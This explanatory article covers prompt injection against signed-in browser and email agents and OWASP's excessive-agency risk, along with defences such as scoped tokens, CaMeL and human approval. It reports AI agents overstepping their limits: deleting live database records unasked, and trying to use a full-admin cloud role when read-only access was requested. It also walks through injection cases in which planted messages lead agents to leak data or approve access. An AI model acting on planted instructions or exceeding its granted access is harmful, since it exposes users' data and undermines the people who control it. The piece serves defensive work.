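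An attacker can steal data through an agent that is signed in to only one site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who then asked a browser agent to summarise the page or the latest message. The agent collected contact names or parts of other messages and passed them to the attacker. A separate browser profile or a list of relevant sites would not keep the agent out of Instagram, because the user had asked it to work there. Planted text can also lead a signed-in agent to expand its own access. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes text on one site that leads an agent to another service's consent page, where it approves access the user never asked for.

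Trail of Bits proposes a stricter rule modelled on the same-origin policy. After reading one site, an agent could send requests only to that site, and after reading a second, it could send none. This would have stopped the Comet attack before the agent opened the Perplexity account page, but it would also stop an agent from taking a recipe to a grocer's website. Wang and colleagues instead label data with the site it came from and ask the user before the agent writes it into another site. In their tests on an open-source browser, this eliminated the leaks and added about 2% to 6% to running time. Neither approach would stop the Instagram theft if the agent sent the stolen messages through Instagram's own chat, because the data would never leave the site.

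## Excessive agency and the case for least privilege

Brave's separate browser profile is one way to give an agent less access than its user has. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks, recommends limiting agents' access in its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list for people who build programs on large language models. One of the ten entries is excessive agency, OWASP's name for giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs.

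OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes excessive agency as a flaw that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, regardless of why the model produced it. The reason may be a planted instruction, a badly worded request or a weak model that makes something up.

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes. Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools can do things the task does not require. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may install a ready-made connector that can also edit and delete them, or may forget to remove a plugin left over from testing. Excessive permissions means that a tool's account has more access than the tool needs, as when a tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also change and delete records. Excessive autonomy means that the agent can take a high-impact step, such as deleting a user's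 files, without anyone confirming it.

### The mailbox assistant

OWASP gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send them. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions that make the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

OWASP offers three remedies, which a developer can combine. One uses OAuth, a standard way for a user to give a program access to an account without sharing the password. The mail provider issues the program a token with a scope, which lists what the token permits.

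| Setup | What the attacker's email can still cause | What prevents worse |
|---|---|---|
| Tool can read and send | Theft of anything sensitive in the inbox | Only the model's own resistance |
| Tool has no send function | A false or incomplete summary | The tool's code |
| Token has a read-only scope | A false or incomplete summary | The mail provider, which rejects any attempt to send |
| User reviews and sends every draft | A false summary, or a draft to the attacker containing private data | The user, if they notice |

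A read-only tool and a read-only scope both stop the agent from sending mail, but they can fail independently. If the developer only removes the send function from the tool, the token behind it can still send mail. An agent that can also run commands on the same computer might find that token and use it directly. If the token has a read-only scope, the provider rejects any attempt to send mail with it.

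Neither remedy limits what the assistant can read, so it could still leak the inbox through another tool that reaches the internet. If a provider bundles saving drafts and sending into one scope, the developer of an assistant that drafts replies also has to block sending in the tool. OWASP suggests a rate limit on sending to reduce the damage. That would slow an attacker who wants thousands of messages but wouldn't help much against one who wants a single password-reset email.

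### Whose account the agent uses

A company that runs one agent for all its staff may connect it to the document store through a single account that can open everyone's files. OWASP counts this as excessive permissions. Anyone who can steer the agent can get files that the employee using it is not allowed to open, as in the confused deputy problem. OWASP recommends that the agent act as the user it is working for, so that the store returns only the files that user may read.

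OWASP also asks for the minimum privileges necessary. For example, a tool that reads a user's code repository should have the user sign in through OAuth and request the narrowest scope that works. Without this requirement, the advice that an agent act as its user would allow full credentials, since an agent with the user's login already does so.

OWASP also says the receiving system should authorise every request, instead of relying on the model to decide whether an action is allowed. An agent that recommends products might need to read the products table in a database. The database should block it from reading other tables or changing any records. In the Supabase scenario, the agent's role bypassed the rules that would have enforced some of these limits.

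Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list and co-led the 2026 edition, gives much the same advice. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) lists Wilson's remedies as read-only tools, the user's own scoped identity, a policy check between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Constantin notes that Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, told ReversingLabs, another security company, that an agent's credentials should also expire quickly and be revocable. Both men have a commercial interest in this advice, though a developer can follow much of it with permissions that databases and mail providers already offer.

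### Dropping to the sender's level

These measures mostly set an agent's access in advance. David C quotes a rule that would instead vary access with each message, by dropping the model's privileges to those of the party whose text it is reading.

A stranger can send a message to someone's mailbox but can't read or change anything in it. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore stop an assistant from searching the inbox or sending mail as the user while a stranger's email is in its input. The assistant could still summarise that email and draft a reply using earlier messages in the same exchange, because the stranger has already seen them. If the reply depended on the user's calendar, the assistant would have to ask the user first.

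The rule is harder to apply to a morning summary, because if the assistant reads twenty messages from twenty people together, any one of them can distort what it reports about the others. A developer could avoid this by running the model separately on each message, without tools, and having ordinary software combine the summaries. The rule also requires knowing whose text the model is reading. When a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the colleague's address doesn't reliably show who wrote the instructions in it.

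### What narrow access costs

An email assistant is less useful if it can't consult the rest of the inbox while answering a message. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, makes a broader version of this objection in ReversingLabs' article. He argues that an AI system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it has enough agency, so restricting it makes it both less capable and less secure. He agrees in principle with containing the damage, but he expects companies to respond by adding more and more approval steps. He says nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it behaves differently on every run. He would focus on detecting failures quickly and letting the system adapt.

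Quick detection helps when someone can undo the failure, as with a bad change to a program, but it helps much less once an attacker has read a password or received a payment. If nobody can predict what an agent will do, that is another reason to limit its permissions, because a read-only token blocks changes whatever the agent tries to do.

Maccherone is right that people value the access, or at least dislike the interruptions. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

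CaMeL, a design published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, tries to keep an agent useful by controlling where data can go. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the date in a venue's email and add it to the calendar. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the date and creates the entry. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every tool call against a policy.

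An instruction planted in an email to forward the inbox can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program without seeing the email. The attacker can still supply a false date in the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and the design works poorly for some tasks. If a user says "do what my landlord's email asks", the agent can't plan the steps until it has read the email.

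### Misuse within the scope

An attacker can do harm without exceeding the agent's permissions. If an assistant leaves a bank's fraud warning out of a summary, the mail provider can confirm that the assistant was allowed to read the message, but it can't tell that the user would want to know about the warning. A shopping agent with read access to just one table might recommend a product because the seller planted instructions in the product's description. An assistant that can write only to colleagues could send the accounts department a false payment request from the user's real address.

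Under least privilege, an attacker may still gain control of the agent's tools, which is David C's worst case, but those tools can do less damage. A developer evaluating a permission scope therefore has to consider what an attacker could do with it, as well as whether the task requires it. Even the minimum permissions for some tasks are dangerous. An agent that pays invoices needs permission to make payments, and the receiving system can cap the amount or restrict the recipients but can't determine which invoices are genuine. OWASP recommends human approval for such high-impact actions.

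### How well people review an agent's actions

Anthropic's study of human approval had discouraging results, with only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refusing a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic hired the testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. The vendor changed only the text of the permission request, so nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it.

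Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The overlap between its decisions and the testers' follows from Anthropic's figures:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone, and about a tenth would still have got through. Willison also pointed to the 11% that auto mode missed.

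Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at risk, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. The comparison didn't measure how often auto mode blocks safe commands, and it didn't test prompt injection. It also can't show how carefully someone would check a single large payment, because the dangerous command came among a series of routine requests.

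The number of requests seems to affect how carefully people review them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may often reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger, but they are evidently reading it. Approval should therefore work better when an agent rarely has to ask. Narrow permissions reduce the number of requests, since an assistant that can't send mail never needs to ask whether it may.

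### What the incident records show

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10, which moved excessive agency from sixth place to third and kept its three causes unchanged. In *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a close reading of the new edition on a Taiwanese technology forum, Eric (2026) describes a diagram in which OWASP classes excessive agency mainly as an amplifier. On this view, an attack usually starts somewhere else, for instance with a planted instruction, and the agent's access determines how much harm follows.

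Earlier editions relied on the judgement of practitioners. This time, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read them and found that 6,639 (86%) were detailed enough to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter. OWASP gave the vote more weight so that one unrepresentative year of data couldn't override it.

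Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that excessive agency's rankings by practitioner vote and by incident count matched closely. The rankings differed sharply for prompt injection, which practitioners put first but which would not have made the top ten by incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk.

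Another explanation is that practitioners overrate the threat. The security company Mend.io comes close to saying this in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*. It argues that practitioners think mainly about attackers, while the records point to failures in which the model was wrong and something downstream relied on its output. Misinformation, OWASP's category for such errors, ranked near the bottom of the list in the vote but near the top by incidents. Mend.io calls these failures the most expensive, but a count of incidents doesn't establish what they cost.

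Effective defences and a small threat would both produce few incidents, so the counts don't show which explanation is right. Telling them apart would require data on how often attackers succeed against agents with weak defences. Vulnerability databases may also omit many injections, because they mostly record flaws in particular products. For example, Invariant Labs found no flaw in the code of GitHub's server when it staged its theft through a planted issue. The records are also weak evidence of criminal use, since a database can list a vulnerability that no criminal has exploited.

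Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The July test, in which every attack on Claude models in auto mode failed, is evidence against this for the best models. The new edition nevertheless assumes that any model will sometimes be fooled and advises developers to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when that happens.

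The excessive agency category includes damage from ordinary model errors as well as injections, so its rise to third place isn't evidence that injections are becoming more common. Anthropic found damage from such errors in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The agent did serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

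Least privilege also limits the damage from these errors. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the attempt. If Claude's credentials hadn't allowed it to grant that role, the cloud provider would have refused the request even if auto mode had missed it.
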